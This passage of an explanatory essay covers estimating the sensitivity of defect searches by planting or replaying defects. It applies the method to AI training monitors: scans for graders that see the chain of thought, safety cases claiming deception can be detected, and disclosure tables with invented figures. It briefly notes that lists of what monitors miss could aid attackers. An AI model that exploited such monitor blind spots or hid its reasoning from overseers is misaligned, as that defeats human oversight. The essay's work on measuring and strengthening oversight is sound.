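Most of these calculations require the sensitivity of the search, which a company can estimate by planting defects. An engineer adds known defects to a copy of the software, and the searchers examine the copy without knowing where those defects are. The share they find is the estimate.

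Suppose engineers plant 20 defects and the searchers find 12 of them, along with 6 real ones. Sensitivity is about 60 percent, which suggests 10 real defects in total, 4 of them unfound. With only 20 plants, however, the 95 percent range for sensitivity is 36 to 81 percent, so the number of real defects could be anywhere from 7 to 17, even before allowing for chance in the 6 real finds. Even if the searchers find all 20 plants, the rule of three implies that the search could still be missing up to about 15 percent of such defects.

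Deliberately planted defects are misleading when they differ from real ones. People tend to plant mistakes that are easy to invent, such as a reversed comparison in one line, while many real defects arise from interactions between components. In the next example, searchers find 90 percent of easy defects and 20 percent of hard ones.

| Invented figures | Easy | Hard | Found | Apparent sensitivity |
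|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted defects | 40 | 10 | 38 | 76% |
| Real defects | 10 | 40 | 17 | 34% |

An analyst who applied the 76 percent to the 17 real finds would estimate 22 defects in total, with 5 unfound, when 33 are actually unfound. It is therefore better to measure sensitivity separately for each type of defect, and to include types that other companies have reported, such as a filter that skips one class of traffic. Someone outside the search team should choose the planted defects, since people who know how a search works may unconsciously choose ones it can find. The engineers also need a complete list of the planted defects so that none reaches the real system.

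A company can also replay past defects by restoring the version of the software from just before a fix and running the current search on it. These defects are real, so they lack the artificial simplicity of planted ones, but they were all easy enough for somebody to find. Defects that the same search originally found are almost useless here. Those revealed by user complaints, an outside report or an accident are better. If the current search finds 3 of 10 such defects, its sensitivity to defects of that kind is about 30 percent.

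If the search tool is an AI model, its training data may describe the defect or its fix, so it could recognize an old mistake that it would never have discovered on its own. The company should use defects whose fixes became available only after the model's training data ended, and remove any later notes or tests from the restored version.

Replays can also test monitoring. For example, OpenAI's scan for graders that saw the chain of thought could be tried on old runs where people had found such exposure by other means. If a scan catches exposure that affects every request but misses exposure that affects one task in a thousand, it needs a separate sensitivity figure for each.

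### Safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases for training the most capable models. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have prepared them for decades.

A safety case starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them directly. A case for a training run might claim that developers can use the chain of thought to detect deception. This depends on the claim that no grader reads the chain of thought, which might in turn rest on a review of the routing code, a sample of grader inputs and an automatic scan during the run. By the calculations above, if none of 300 sampled inputs contains the chain of thought, the sample supports the claim that at most 1 percent of all inputs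 do. The scan supports very little until someone has measured its sensitivity.

The case must be ready before training begins, so its evidence must come from trial runs and earlier models. It should therefore state which changes would invalidate it, such as a new grader or data format. It also needs a plan for defects found during the run. If monitors detect exposure after a tenth of the run, the company must already have decided whether to continue, return to an earlier copy of the weights or start again.

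Shared causes of failure can undermine a case that otherwise looks strong. Suppose two safeguards each fail 1 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 times. But if one in ten failures of the first comes from a shared mistake that also disables the second, they fail together about once in 900 times. Logging software is a likely source of such mistakes, since several monitors may depend on the same logs.

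A more general objection is that the people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, and may look mainly for evidence in its favour. The British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 had a safety case when it caught fire in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review concluded that the case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed an aircraft with a 30-year flying record must be safe. A company could make the same mistake with a training stack that has never had a known incident. Reviewers should therefore have the time and access to look for evidence against the case, and should estimate sensitivity themselves where they can.

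### What a developer would have to disclose

An outsider can check a rate only if the developer discloses the figures behind it. The following invented disclosure is about training runs in which a grader saw the chain of thought.

| Item | Invented disclosure | Why an outsider needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Count and definition | 6 affected runs, counting any run with at least one exposed attempt; 2 original mistakes | Counting mistakes instead of runs would give a third of the total |
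| Runs examined | 240 of 300, chosen at random | Without the denominator, 6 could be a high rate or a low one |
| Effort | One scan of all attempts in each run, plus 80 hours of manual review | Next year's count will be comparable only if the search is similar |
| Sensitivity | The scan found 17 of 20 planted exposures, including 3 of 6 rare ones | The count leaves out whatever the scan missed |
| Delays | Median of 5 months from introduction to discovery, 2 weeks to repair and 3 months to disclosure | Counts for recent months are incomplete |

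With these figures, an outsider can estimate that the scan missed about one affected run among the 240 (6/0.85 is about 7). The same rate implies about two more among the 60 runs nobody examined. The company probably has around three affected runs that it doesn't know about, and more if many of the exposures are rare ones, because the scan found only half of those. If the company had left out the 60 oldest runs because their logs no longer existed, the estimate for those runs would be much less reliable.

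Some of this information is commercially sensitive, such as how many training runs a company conducts or how much computing time it spends looking for defects. The company could give exact figures to an independent reviewer and publish percentages, as long as the reviewer confirms the definitions and denominators. A detailed account of what a filter or monitor misses could help an attacker, so the company could publish the overall sensitivity figure and keep the list of missed planted defects private until it has fixed the weaknesses.

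A developer that wants outsiders to trust its forecasts should also publish each one before the period it covers, with a range and the search method it assumes. Outsiders can then compare the forecast with the number of defects later found, as they could with FIRST's forecasts.
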